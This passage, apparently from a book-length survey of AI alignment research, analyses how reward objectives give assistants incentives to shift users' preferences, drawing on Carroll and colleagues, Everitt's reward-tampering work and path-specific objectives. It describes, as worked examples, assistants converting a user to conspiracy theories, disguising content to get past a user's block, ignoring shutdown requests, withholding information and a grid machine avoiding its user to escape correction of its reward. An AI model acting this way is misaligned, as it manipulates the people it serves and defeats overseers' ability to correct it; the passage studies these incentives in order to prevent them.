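Carroll and colleagues prove that real-time reward creates the same incentive in a broader class of cases than Bob's invented example. Their theorem covers any finite DR-MDP with deterministic transitions and two values of θ, where the person starts with one θ and permanently switches to the other only if the system takes a particular influencing action in a particular state. The system may need several steps to reach that state.

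The theorem compares two long-run averages of real-time reward per step. One is the highest average the system can achieve without ever influencing her, and the other is an average it can achieve after influencing her. If the second exceeds the first by any fixed margin, every policy that is optimal for real-time reward influences her whenever the horizon is long enough.

The proof works because influence loses reward only at the start, while its benefits continue. Reaching the right state and taking the influencing action requires a fixed number of steps, so it can lose only a fixed amount of reward. Those steps don't affect the long-run average. If each later step is better by an average of ε, the advantage over a horizon of H steps grows roughly as ε × H and eventually exceeds the initial loss. Because the model is finite, there are only finitely many non-influencing policies, so at some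 horizon the influencing policy earns more reward than all of them.

The theorem doesn't apply to Bob, because he reverts when the system stops, but it does apply to Alice, the user from the earlier example whom reassurance puts permanently at ease about her diet. Over H steps, constant reassurance yields a reward of 2H − 4 (−2 for the first step and 2 for each one after), while leaving her alone yields H, so reassurance yields more if there are at least five steps. If the first reassurance were a hundred times as unpleasant, at −200, steering her would still yield more after 202 steps, which is less than seven months of daily conversations.

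The result depends on adding up rewards without discounting later ones. With a discount factor γ and no end date, the gain of 1 at every step after the first adds up to γ/(1 − γ). Reassuring Alice lowers her reward at the first step by 3 compared with leaving her alone, so steering gives a higher total only if γ is above 0.75. In the version where the first reassurance is worth −200, γ would have to exceed about 0.995. Heavy discounting, like a short horizon, can therefore remove this incentive, though a short horizon can also leave the later harms of other influence out of the total.

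The theorem requires only that the person's new preferences be easier to satisfy in the long run. A teacher who gives a bored pupil a lasting love of mathematics could meet this condition, so the theorem does not show that the influence is harmful.

### Defending the sum

A defender of real-time reward can accept these calculations but deny that they reveal a fault. If Bob's numbers are right, converting him causes one bad step and nine very good ones. The defender can ask why the preferences Bob holds for only one step should override those he holds for the other nine.

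Another of Carroll and colleagues' examples makes this defence more attractive. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her, even when she is tired and would object. The rewards and transitions are identical to Bob's, but someone who would leave Bob alone might well nudge Diana. Maximising real-time reward leads to influence in both cases. Carroll and colleagues take the pair as evidence that no general formula can give the right answer from the mathematical structure alone, because any such formula has to treat Bob and Diana alike.

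Carroll and colleagues also question two assumptions behind the defence. The first is that how well a life goes is proportional to the sum of how well each step goes, which philosophers dispute. Carroll and colleagues accept this for the sake of argument, since every objective they compare also adds up steps. The second is that the 100 from converted Bob and the −100 from original Bob are on a common scale. Even if such a scale exists, a system has to learn the numbers from fallible feedback, and small errors in them can change whether it converts him.

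Another defence is that the example understates original Bob's objection. If becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad, he should rate the first step much lower, and lower still when the horizon is long. Over ten steps, he would have to rate it below −800 to make inaction the better policy. But then he would be choosing his rating for its effect on the result, and converted Bob could do the same. If converted Bob raised his rating of conspiracy theories from 100 to 200, original Bob would have to rate the first step below −1,700. Neither has any reason to stop, so the ratings would never settle.

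The most serious problem arises when the two selves agree. Carroll and colleagues describe a person with two possible values of θ. Inaction is worth 5 and an influencing action 0 under the first θ, compared with 25 and 20 under the second. The influencing action gives her the second θ for the next step, and inaction returns her to the first. Both selves prefer inaction by 5 points at every step, so there is no normative ambiguity. But the second self rates both actions 20 points higher, so maximising real-time reward favours keeping her in that state.

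Over ten steps, the best policy for real-time reward influences her on the first nine steps and does nothing on the last. It earns 185, compared with 50 for doing nothing throughout. It earns 5 instead of 50 when judged by the first θ alone, and 205 instead of 250 when judged by the second. Both selves therefore consider it worse than inaction, but the system follows it because moving her to a θ that gives higher rewards increases the total.

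Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect what the selves agree on, but they acknowledge that someone could instead doubt that this agreement is enough. The right choice depends largely on what the extra 20 points represent. If the influencing action relieves her depression and makes everything in her life feel better, leaving her depressed seems hard to justify. If it only makes her use higher numbers, the system has gained 135 points by repeatedly doing something she dislikes. Real-time reward is the same in both cases, so it cannot be a complete account of how to help her.

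### A kitchen partner who comes to like onions

Carroll and colleagues also describe a case in which the human, unlike Bob and Diana, has actions of her own. It is based on the cooperative video game Overcooked. A human and a robot make soup by putting onions into pots and using plates to carry the finished soups to a counter. Each soup needs three onions and one plate and is worth 25 points. The human also cares about which job she does. Her θ lies between 0 and 1, and she gets a reward of θ for each onion she delivers and 1 − θ for each plate. Doing a job makes her like it more. Every onion she delivers moves θ halfway to 1, and every plate moves it halfway to 0.

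Suppose she starts at θ = 0 and so enjoys only delivering plates. If she handles the plates, she gets 1 extra point per soup. If she liked only onions and delivered all three, she would get 3. A robot that maximises real-time reward can therefore have an incentive to block the plates until she gives up and starts delivering onions. The first onion gives her no pleasure, the second is worth 0.5 and the third 0.75, after which her θ is 0.875. Maximising final reward creates the same incentive.

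The gain is at most 2 points per soup, so the blockade is worthwhile only if it wastes little time or the game is long. If the pair delivers one fewer soup because of it, they lose 26 points, counting the pleasure of delivering the plate, and need about 14 more soups to make up the loss. Carroll and colleagues analyze the incentives but don't train a robot on this version of the game, so the example doesn't show that a learning system would find the strategy.

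It does show that steering requires no persuasion or deception. The robot removes the option she likes, and she takes the other one because she also cares about the score. Each onion seems harmless when she picks it up, and delivering it is the best thing she can do for the team at that moment.

### If Bob can refuse

An assistance game gives the human actions, which she might be able to use to protect herself. Carroll and colleagues do not give Bob this option. An extension of their example, whose conclusions are not theirs, lets Bob block the conspiracy theories at any step without penalty and counts a blocked step as a step of inaction. Whether this protects him depends on the standard he uses to decide whether to block.

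If Bob acts on his present θ, he blocks conspiracy theories at every step and stays as he is, because he rates each future step with them at −100 and each step without them at 10. Over ten steps, the assistant's real-time reward is then 100, when it could have been 800. But original Bob values the course of events that earns the assistant 800 at −1,000. The two players no longer share a payoff, so this is no longer an assistance game. The assistant has a reason to get around the block, for instance by disguising the content.

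A single failure also ends the protection, because it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who wants the content and has no reason to block it. If the block has a 1% chance of failing at each step, Bob has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps unconverted. Original Bob could guard against his later self removing the block by making it permanent. But if Diana permanently blocked her trainer's nudges while she was tired, she would never get the exercise that her energised self wants.

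Suppose that Bob and the assistant both maximise summed real-time reward. They share a payoff again, so the game has its usual form. At the first of ten steps, Bob lets the conspiracy theories through for a total of 800 rather than 100, even though his present θ favours blocking them. The free action makes no difference. With a horizon of one or two steps, he would want to block the content, but the assistant would have no reason to show it. If both players maximised final reward, he would let it through at every horizon.

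The power to refuse therefore protects Bob only if he can act on a standard different from the assistant's. Including the human as a player does not provide such a standard, because the game's shared payoff determines what counts as playing well. Refusing also has a practical drawback. In the kitchen example, the team would lose points if the human refused to touch the onions, even if she knew what the robot was doing.

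Being able to ask the assistant to stop protects Bob even less than being able to block it. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the system already knows Bob's θ, so his request gives it no new information, and a system that maximises real-time reward would continue. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, study systems that must respond properly to a request to shut down. They note that assistance-game agents may ignore a human's instructions if she is not fully rational or if the agents start with inaccurate beliefs about her values.

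Carey and Everitt's own standard, shutdown instructability, has three requirements. The system must be certain to shut down when the human asks. It must ensure that she asks whenever continuing would have lower expected utility for her than shutting down. And it must avoid making itself indispensable, so that shutting it down never has negative expected utility for her. They prove that such a system has non-negative expected utility for the human, but note that it may still influence her mood or preferences if it does enough good at the same time. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

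### Changed preferences and distorted reports

An assistant can also change what people say or see without changing what they want. The main example in Carey and Everitt's paper is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. The user's values, θ, are fixed, but the chatbot can shape the conversation so that she doesn't tell it to stop. Under one possible policy, it manipulates what she asks for and then does the opposite. Her instruction is then unreliable, but the chatbot still shuts down when it should because it has worked out what she values.

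In an assistance game, the assistant's payoff is the reward itself, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), not the human's report of it. An assistant that tricked an unhappy user into pressing a "satisfied" button would gain nothing from the button press, but its payoff would rise if it changed her θ so that she really was satisfied. The game therefore removes a direct incentive to falsify reports but leaves the incentive to change preferences. Systems that learn from clicks or ratings can have both incentives, because they receive reports rather than the reward itself.

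An assistant that shares the human's reward can still have reasons to limit what she sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which θ is fixed but neither player necessarily sees the whole state. It defines interference as an action that gives the human less information about the state than another action with the same effects on the state and the immediate reward.

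They prove that such an assistant sometimes has to interfere with what the human observes in order to play optimally. If it has private information and no better way to convey it, it can signal that information through its choice of what to let her see. It may also withhold information to learn her preferences from what she chooses without it. This second reason disappears if she plays optimally or can tell the assistant her preferences directly. The assistant can also have a reason to withhold information if the human makes more mistakes when she has complete information, because knowing less can make her decision easier.

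In all these cases the assistant pursues the θ the human already has. Emmons and colleagues show that a human who knows the game and the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, because interference makes her less certain without making her probabilities systematically wrong. They therefore avoid calling interference deception. Real users rarely know an assistant's policy, so the same behaviour could leave them with false beliefs.

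The boundary is less clear in a DR-MDP, where θ can include beliefs as well as preferences. If the system converts Bob by hiding evidence against a conspiracy theory, his θ changes even if he cares about the same things as before. Showing him the evidence might restore his earlier judgement. If he has instead come to enjoy conspiracy theories for their own sake, correcting his beliefs may not change his ratings. Better information can't undo the change in the kitchen example either. If asked which job she prefers, the human there would truthfully say that she likes delivering onions.

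## Serving one chosen preference: the original or an idealised one

Under real-time and final reward, the assistant's actions help determine which θ will score them. A simple remedy is to pick one θ that the assistant cannot move and let it score every step, whatever the person later comes to want. Carroll and colleagues examine two versions. Initial reward uses θ₀, the θ the person has at the start. Privileged reward uses θ*, which someone has judged to be the correct θ, such as the one the person would have if she were better informed:

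initial reward = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀)

privileged reward = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ*)

Neither sum includes the person's θ at step t, so the assistant gets no reward merely because the person has changed. If Bob starts with his original outlook, an assistant that maximises initial reward therefore does not influence him, however long the horizon.

Developers come close to optimising initial reward when they train a reward model on people's judgements and then train a system to maximise that fixed model's score. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose developers first learn a user's preferences, then train it on long simulated conversations. If the user initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot has an incentive to encourage them, even if the user would have come to question them later. Real reward models usually mix the judgements of many people at different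 times. Carroll and colleagues liken this to privileged reward, with a θ* that perhaps nobody has ever held.

### Optimising the current reward function

The idea of judging the future by a present standard comes from older research on machines that interfere with their own goals. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies systems that can gain by altering the process that produces their reward. In its model, the reward that the designers intend never changes, but the implemented reward function can. This function is a program that the user can update and the machine can sometimes alter.

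Their running example is a machine that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds in a goal area, but the program at first rewards rocks instead. Two numbers, each +1 or −1, set the reward for a diamond and for a rock. The user corrects both numbers if the machine passes her square, and the machine flips a number by stepping on the square that holds it. A standard reinforcement learner sets both numbers to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

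Everitt and colleagues credit the remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed in 2007 that a machine should evaluate its plans by the reward function it has when it makes them. At step k it maximises Σₜ R(sₜ; θₖ) rather than Σₜ R(sₜ; θₜ), where θₖ is the program's settings at that step. Changing the later settings then does not directly add to the total. However, the machine will still follow those settings later, and its behaviour depends on whether it plans for this.

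| Machine | Standard for later steps | Assumption about its later actions | Behaviour in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | The settings at each step | They follow the later settings | Sets both numbers to +1 and collects everything |
| Plans for changes in its goal | The current settings | They follow the later settings | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Ignores changes in its goal | The current settings | They follow the current settings | Doesn't avoid the user, and gathers diamonds |

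The machine that plans for changes to its reward function avoids the user because her correction would make it stop gathering rocks, while the machine that ignores such changes has no reason to avoid her. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

They argue that a machine that ignores changes in its goal has no incentive to influence its later reward functions if its reward depends only on the state of the world and its reward function is private. A private reward function affects the world only through the machine's own actions. A program inside a machine can be private, but a person's preferences cannot, because they affect the world through her actions too. If the assistant changes what Alice wants, it changes what she does, and therefore the outcomes that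 θ₀ evaluates. A fixed θ₀ therefore removes the direct reward for changing her preferences, but the assistant can still be rewarded indirectly, through her actions.

### Reward lock-in

The kitchen game shows this indirect incentive. Suppose the human at first enjoys only delivering plates, and wanders into a corner with a second supply of onions. She could carry one back with almost no extra effort, which would help the team's score. But delivering it would move her θ from 0 to 0.5, and she might then prefer to work with onions. Working with onions earns no reward under her initial θ, so a robot that maximises initial reward has an incentive to stop her delivering the first one. Since a soup is worth far more than her pleasure in delivering a plate, blocking her is worthwhile only if it barely lowers the team's score. In the same kitchen, real-time reward gave the robot a reason to block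 the plates instead, so that she would come to like onions.

Carroll and colleagues call it reward lock-in when an AI system keeps a person at a θ she would otherwise have left. They adapt the term from "value lock-in", which other writers use for the worry that advanced AI could fix a whole society's values in place.

Lock-in can also occur when the assistant does not aim to preserve θ. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant first learns his preferences, his initial θ favours conspiracy theories at every step, so the assistant shows them constantly. This content also keeps him a conspiracy theorist, whereas he would have returned to his original outlook if the assistant had done nothing.

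Suppose that Bob also has a 1% chance each day of recovering his original outlook, even while the assistant is showing him conspiracy theories. On such a day he would rather be left alone, but the assistant still scores the day by his initial θ, shows him more and usually converts him again by the next day. Periodic retraining, in which the developers learn his preferences afresh and replace θ₀, would usually not help, because he is converted on 99 days out of 100 and would then ask for more of the same. If the developers collect his ratings once a month, they will wait more than eight years, on average, to reach him on a day when he objects.

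An assistant that rereads θ at every step and plans by the latest reading does better here. Carroll and colleagues describe this procedure as essentially identical to the one in which Everitt and colleagues' machine ignores changes in its goal. Bob first recovers his original outlook after about 100 days on average, and on that day the assistant stops and he keeps it. But if he never recovers by chance, every reading is the same and rereading θ makes no difference. The initial θ protects him only if he starts using the assistant before anything has distorted his preferences, and many people who start using a new assistant have already spent years with recommender systems.

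### The poet who gets his wish

Maximising initial reward can also move a person away from the θ that defines it. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Their character, also called Derek, wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start, but once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it.

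Under initial reward, every step is scored by the θ Derek starts with, when he is ambitious. That θ values the life of a poet highly, so the assistant encourages him to start. He becomes a poet, and his θ changes to one that rates this life at −10 per step. The assistant's objective still uses the old θ, so the best policy is to keep encouraging him. After 100 steps as a poet, his total reward for those steps under his new θ is −1,000.

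The assistant would choose the same policy even if it made him more miserable. If the figure were −1,000 per step instead of −10, the initial-reward sum would stay the same, because his later θ doesn't appear in it. This is why Carroll and colleagues conclude that initial reward can be arbitrarily bad when judged by real-time reward. The assistant's score doesn't depend on what people come to want, which was supposed to protect them from manipulation but also means that the score doesn't count their regret.

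Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy. If he is merely unhappy and still thinks the poetry worthwhile, a defender can reasonably say that he got what he asked for. But in the example he no longer wants the life at all, and the assistant puts its effort into overcoming his reluctance to continue. Someone who accepts misery for the sake of an ambition has not necessarily agreed to stay miserable after losing that ambition.

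In Derek's case, the change of θ is a side effect of giving him what he wanted. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, which they admit is rather implausible, the assistant changes a man's θ as a means of getting him what he wanted. The man wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he drinks one and rates each day at −1. An assistant that maximises initial reward makes him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, because he then drinks two. Under his initial θ, he would rate such a day at 0. Under his new θ, he rates it at −5, because he is anxious and still misses his target. Over 30 days, he would rate his life at −150, compared with −30 if the assistant had left him alone.

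If the assistant reread θ at every step, it would help Derek by no longer urging him on once he came to dislike being a poet. But its first move would be the same, because it plans as though his present θ will not change, so it would not foresee that it was about to make him unhappy. If giving up poetry revived his ambition, the assistant would start encouraging him again. Everitt and colleagues describe the same kind of reversal in their grid, where a machine may push rocks into the goal area for a while and then have to clear them out to make room for diamonds.

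### Binding a later self

People sometimes want an assistant to disregard what they will say later. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and tells them to ignore his pleas for release. The social theorist Jon Elster made this the central image of *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), a study of how people bind themselves against foreseeable weakness. In psychiatry, a Ulysses contract is an advance agreement in which a patient with a recurring illness consents to treatment she expects to refuse during an episode. Alice makes a small contract of this kind when she asks the assistant to refuse any future order of unhealthy food.

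Initial reward handles such cases well. An assistant that rereads θ at every step would untie Ulysses as soon as he heard the song, and would order Alice's burger as soon as she wanted it. On this view, apparent lock-in is sometimes what the person asked for, and an assistant that follows every change of mind cannot help someone keep a resolution.

The reply succeeds for Ulysses because he chose the restriction himself to guard against a change he foresaw, it lasts only until the ship has passed the island, and he will agree afterwards that the crew were right. Alice also chose her restriction, but she gave it no end. If she asks for fast food because she is hungry late at night, refusing may be what she wanted. But if a doctor has since told her that fast food had nothing to do with her symptoms, an assistant that still refuses is enforcing the restriction after her reason for it has gone.

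Initial reward also binds people who never asked to be bound. It treats everything in θ₀ as a permanent commitment, including tastes the person held lightly and opinions she expected to outgrow. A defender could limit the binding to cases where the person requested it, but then the authority would come from the request and its terms, and most of θ₀ would lose its special status.

The terms are hard to state in the DR-MDP because its reward functions evaluate states and actions, and cannot directly evaluate a change from one θ to another. Alice therefore has no direct way to say "refuse me while I am hungry, but let me go if I have thought it over". Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models could include reward functions that evaluate such changes. Her initial θ could then assign higher reward to some changes of mind than to others.

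This extension would help Alice, but it would not solve Bob's problem. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant arrives, he might ask it to protect him from ever losing faith in his theories, and he might foresee his later objections as accurately as Ulysses did. To honour Alice's contract and reject Bob's, the assistant needs a reason to trust one initial θ over another, which is the judgement that privileged reward makes explicit.

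### What the person would want if she knew more

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed settling ethical questions by how an ideal observer would react, where an ideal observer knows all the facts and can vividly perceive everything they involve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, applied a related idea to machines in 2004. His coherent extrapolated volition is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together. Carroll and colleagues apply the same reasoning to one person. A more modest version, which they attribute to Owain Evans and colleagues (2015), tries to correct for known biases when inferring a person's preferences from her behaviour. If she eats a donut she had resolved to avoid, for example, that isn't treated as proof that she prefers donuts.

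An idealised θ* can allow for growth. The user of the therapy chatbot endorses unhealthy thoughts now, but if he would reject them after reflection, θ* favours helping him question them. A θ* that matches Bob's original outlook favours leaving him alone, even if he is already converted when the assistant meets him. Bob's and Diana's cases have the same mathematical structure, but privileged reward can treat them differently because a designer can choose the original θ for him and the energised θ for her.

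All of this depends on the designer choosing the right preference. If the designer picks converted Bob's θ, an assistant maximising privileged reward will show him conspiracy theories for ever. The poet's problem also remains. If θ* is Derek's ambition to write, the assistant still drives him into a life he hates. A better θ* would take account of how he will feel about that life and rate it lower in advance, but the designer would first have to decide how much his later misery counts against his ambition.

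Initial reward uses the preferences of someone who exists and can be asked about them. Under privileged reward, the person may never hold the θ used to score her life, and the assistant can treat her objections as one more bias to correct. Everitt and colleagues identify a similar weakness in what they call direct learning, which they say includes cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A direct learner optimises the intended reward, which it can neither see nor change, and treats everything the user says as evidence about that reward. It doesn't learn from a correction it judges uninformative. This is fine if the correction is mistaken, but the learner can misjudge a correction that is right.

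Suppose an assistant is unsure whether θ* puts health or pleasure first, and its designer assumes that either kind of person is equally likely to order a donut late at night. Each late order then has the same probability under both hypotheses, so it gives the assistant no evidence for either one. The person could order donuts every night for a year, and explain each time that she means it, without changing the assistant's belief. Only the designer can fix this. Everitt and colleagues point out that the rule linking a user's behaviour to the intended reward cannot be learned from data within the model, because the assistant never observes that reward.

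### Evidence for an idealised θ

Carroll and colleagues see two ways to obtain a person's true reward function. One is to observe her ordinary, biased behaviour and correct for the bias. The other is to put her in a condition where her judgements are unbiased and ask her. They doubt that either is feasible, or that such a function exists at all.

Correcting for bias involves an ambiguity that more data of the same kind cannot remove. A man who vows every morning to avoid donuts and eats one every afternoon may value his health but give in to temptation, or he may value the donut and make the vow because he thinks he ought to. Both explanations predict the same behaviour every day. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general result of this sort, and showed that preferring the simpler explanation is not enough to separate an irrational person's preferences from their biases. An analyst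 has to add an assumption about which behaviour reveals what people really want.

The second route can't be followed fully, because nobody can become omniscient, but it suggests some partial tests. If Alice avoids fast food because of a mistaken belief about her symptoms, someone can give her the medical evidence and see whether her preference changes and stays changed. A stricter test would give many people the same facts in different orders and from different sources. If they ended up with similar preferences wherever they started, that would be some evidence that the facts, rather than the persuader, had produced the result. If the order made a lasting difference, "what she would want if she knew more" would not pick out a single θ*.

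The assistant is a poor choice to run these tests because it selects which facts to present, and presenting them can change θ. An assistant with a stake in the answer could therefore produce the preference it claims to discover. Evidence about θ* is more trustworthy if it comes from people or systems that gain nothing from the result.

Even impartial tests would settle only disagreements that rest on facts. Derek already accepts that poetry might not make him happy, so telling him this again would change nothing. Living as a poet does change his mind, but it is unclear whether this teaches him something he had missed or simply gives him different values. Ambitious Derek could say that the unhappy poet has lost his nerve, while the poet could say that ambitious Derek was in love with the idea of being a poet. Knowing everything that both of them know and feel would not be enough to determine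 which of them should decide.

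## Removing the assistant's gain from influence

A designer who cannot say whether ambitious Derek or unhappy Derek is right could try to build an assistant that gains nothing by turning one into the other. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) recommend this approach for what they call delicate state, which is any part of the world that is hard to specify a reward for and easy to damage deliberately. A person's political beliefs are an example. There may be no defensible ranking of political views, and even if there is one, designers may not trust themselves to write it down.

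### Short and long horizons

Converting Bob to conspiracy theories loses reward at the first step and brings more only later, so a system that considers one step at a time never converts him. Its objective is called myopic reward. At each step t the system maximises the expected value of

R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

and ignores everything that comes after.

Carroll and colleagues identify three effects of horizon length. Some influence takes more steps than a short training interaction allows, so the system never earns reward for it. Influence that loses reward at first, as Bob's conversion does, may not make up the loss before a short horizon ends. These are reasons to keep horizons short. But other influence raises reward immediately and does harm later, and a short horizon can end before the harm occurs.

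Their example of hidden damage is clickbait. Suppose a trusting reader values a day of ordinary news at 2 and a day of clickbait at 3. One day of clickbait permanently disillusions her with the recommendations, so that she then values news at 1 and clickbait at 0. A one-step system shows her clickbait on the first day, because 3 is more than 2, and news on every later day. Over 30 days it earns 32, whereas showing only news would have earned 60.

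A system that plans two days ahead and replans every day avoids this. Clickbait today and news tomorrow would earn 4, while news today and clickbait tomorrow would earn 5. The next day it makes the same comparison and postpones the clickbait again, so it never shows any. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

However, a longer horizon that removes clickbait may also let a system learn how to make its users addicted, which takes more time. As the horizon grows, the same kind of influence can even become optimal and then stop being optimal. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, influence gives a reward of -10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step, while leaving the person alone gives 1 per step. Influence earns more in total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A designer would have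 to know these rewards to choose a safe horizon.

Myopic reward also doesn't help people who have already changed. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, it shows him more conspiracy theories. A system that considers only the current step is also less useful in general, because it never accepts a small loss now for a larger benefit later.

### Regaining a long horizon through retraining

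It can be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Suppose a recommender always picks the video with the highest predicted score, where the score is the total time the user will spend watching in the current session. Carroll and colleagues cite YouTube's 2016 recommender as an example. Picking the top video involves no planning, but the score depends on what the system shows later in the session.

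The developers deploy this recommender, record how long people watched after each choice, update the predictions and deploy it again. Carroll and colleagues point out that this cycle is equivalent to policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method. The new data measure how well the current policy does after each possible choice, and picking the choice with the highest predicted score improves on that policy. If the predictions are accurate enough, repeated rounds converge on the policy that maximizes watch time over the whole session, including through any influence on people that increases watch time within it.

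The earlier example of Alice shows how this can happen. When worried, Alice values a step of being left alone at 1 and a step of reassurance at −2, and reassurance permanently changes these values to 0 and 2. Suppose an assistant picks the action with the higher predicted total value over the rest of a five-step interaction. Its first version leaves her alone, except for rare random choices that provide data about reassurance.

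In these data, the total reward is 5 when the assistant leaves worried Alice alone at the first step. When it reassures her, the total is −2, because it then leaves her alone for four steps that she values at 0. The data also show that someone already at ease prefers reassurance, so the second version leaves worried people alone but reassures anyone at ease. When the developers collect data from this version, an accidental reassurance at the first step is followed by four more that Alice values at 2 each, for a total of 6. This is more than the 5 from leaving her alone, so the third version reassures worried Alice immediately. Two rounds of retraining therefore produced the policy that a planner would have chosen, even though no version planned ahead.

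Carroll and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon of such a system is best thought of as the longest horizon among the metrics it optimises. They add that poor predictions, changing conditions and filters that add variety to recommendations could all weaken the effect, and that no one had yet studied how large it is in practice.

### Tracing how influence pays

Another approach keeps the long horizon but changes which consequences count. This requires a way to tell whether a system gains by changing a person. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) provides one using causal influence diagrams. These diagrams have nodes for the system's decision, the rewards it maximises and other relevant facts, with arrows from causes to effects. For a content recommender, one arrow runs from today's choice of article to today's clicks, another from that choice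 to the reader's tastes tomorrow, and a third from those tastes to tomorrow's clicks.

A system has a control incentive over a variable if it can affect the variable and its reward depends on the result. Later papers call this an instrumental control incentive. In the formal definition, U is the total reward and X the variable. There is a control incentive over X if, under every optimal policy, there is a situation that can occur and an alternative decision d for which

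E[U, with X as it would have been under d] ≠ E[U]

Only X takes the value it would have had under d, and everything else follows from the decision the system actually made. Carey and colleagues prove that a single-decision diagram allows a control incentive over X exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to a reward. A chess program would gain if its opponent resigned immediately, but it has no control incentive over the resignation if none of its moves can cause the opponent to resign.

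Suppose a recommender must choose between a balanced article, which a reader has a 60% chance of clicking, and a partisan one, which she has a 50% chance of clicking. After the balanced article, her tastes stay the same and tomorrow's best article also has a 60% chance of a click. The partisan article makes her tastes more predictable, which raises tomorrow's chance to 90%. The partisan article therefore leads to 1.4 expected clicks and the balanced one to 1.2, so the optimal policy is to show the partisan one. If the recommender showed the partisan article but her tastes stayed the same, as they would have after the balanced one, the expected total would be 1.1. Since 1.1 differs from 1.4, the recommender has a control incentive over her tastes.

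### Ignoring reward that flows through the person

Farquhar and colleagues remove this incentive with what they call a path-specific objective. To score an action a, the designer chooses a default action and calculates

the total reward if the system takes action a, but the delicate state develops as it would have after the default action

In the example, the reader's tastes are the delicate state and the balanced article is the default. The partisan article then scores 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 and the balanced one scores 1.2, so the system shows the balanced one. Showing the partisan article would still change the reader's tastes, but its score no longer includes the extra clicks that this change would bring.

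Initial reward still counts the effects of a person's preferences on her later behaviour, so the robot in the kitchen game had an incentive to keep the human away from the onions. A path-specific objective instead calculates her later behaviour as if the robot's action had not affected her preferences. The robot would then gain nothing from blocking the onions to preserve her taste for plates, so it would no longer have this reason for reward lock-in.

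The objective does not make a system try to keep the delicate state constant. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person stands on the short path, beside a river. The long path is worth 1, and the short path is worth 10 if the person is out of the way. An ordinary optimiser pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. A path-specific objective treats the person as still standing there, so the short path is worth nothing and the robot takes the long one. But if the person falls in for some other reason, or the robot pushes them by accident, the robot takes the short path.

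An assistant would therefore not try to convert Bob, but if it converted him by accident, it could then give him the conspiracy theories he now wanted. Whether that is acceptable depends on how easily such accidents happen.

To use the objective, designers also have to estimate how the person would have developed under the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the state usually changes, or holding the state at its current value. The choice matters a great deal, and people disagree about it. Beyond a single step, designers generally cannot get the answer from experiments on real users and need a simulator or further assumptions, because the calculation combines the consequences of one action with the preferences that would have followed another.

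### Side effects on people

A system with no incentive to change someone can still change her. Suppose the reader has a 70% chance of clicking the partisan article today, instead of 50%. The article's path-specific score is then 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, compared with 1.2 for the balanced article. The system shows the partisan article to get today's click, and her tastes change as much as if the system had aimed to change them.

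Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate state to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to have bad effects on it. They compare this with the difference between safety and security in computing. Making someone type out a command before deleting a project prevents accidents, but it does not stop anyone who wants to delete it. A path-specific objective is useful where deliberate action is dangerous and accidents are rare. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. But they note that this stability could fail if the content that most interests someone with a given outlook would also radicalise them. It is hard to prove that a state is stable, although one bad example can show that it isn't.

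Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulation that David Krueger and colleagues designed in 2020. Neural networks recommend ten types of article to ten types of user and earn a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more active, and users become more interested in whatever the networks show them. Every ten steps, copies of the best networks replace the worst. This selection can favour networks whose users have become more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues changed the score used to choose which networks to copy, calculating it from the tastes users would have had by default.

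Over 100 runs, all three ways of estimating the default reduced the drift in users' tastes compared with ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But tastes still drifted. In this simulation, even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, and accurate recommenders caused more because they showed people the same topics more often.

Carroll and colleagues cite this result as a reason for defining influence incentives more broadly, so that side effects count. For example, a system rewarded only for acting unpredictably has no control incentive over anyone's preferences, but it has an influence incentive if its random behaviour changes them.

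### Using the course preferences would have taken

Two further objectives refer directly to the natural reward evolution, the course θ would take if the system did nothing. Natural-shift reward scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that time under the inaction policy:

natural-shift reward = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) × R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ)

Unlike the initial reward, this objective allows for personal growth. If a user of a therapy chatbot would have come to question his unhealthy thoughts on his own after a year, the chatbot's objective stops reflecting them at that point, whatever he actually thinks.

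Constrained real-time reward scores each step by the person's actual θ, but permits only policies that leave the course of θ unchanged:

maximise Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

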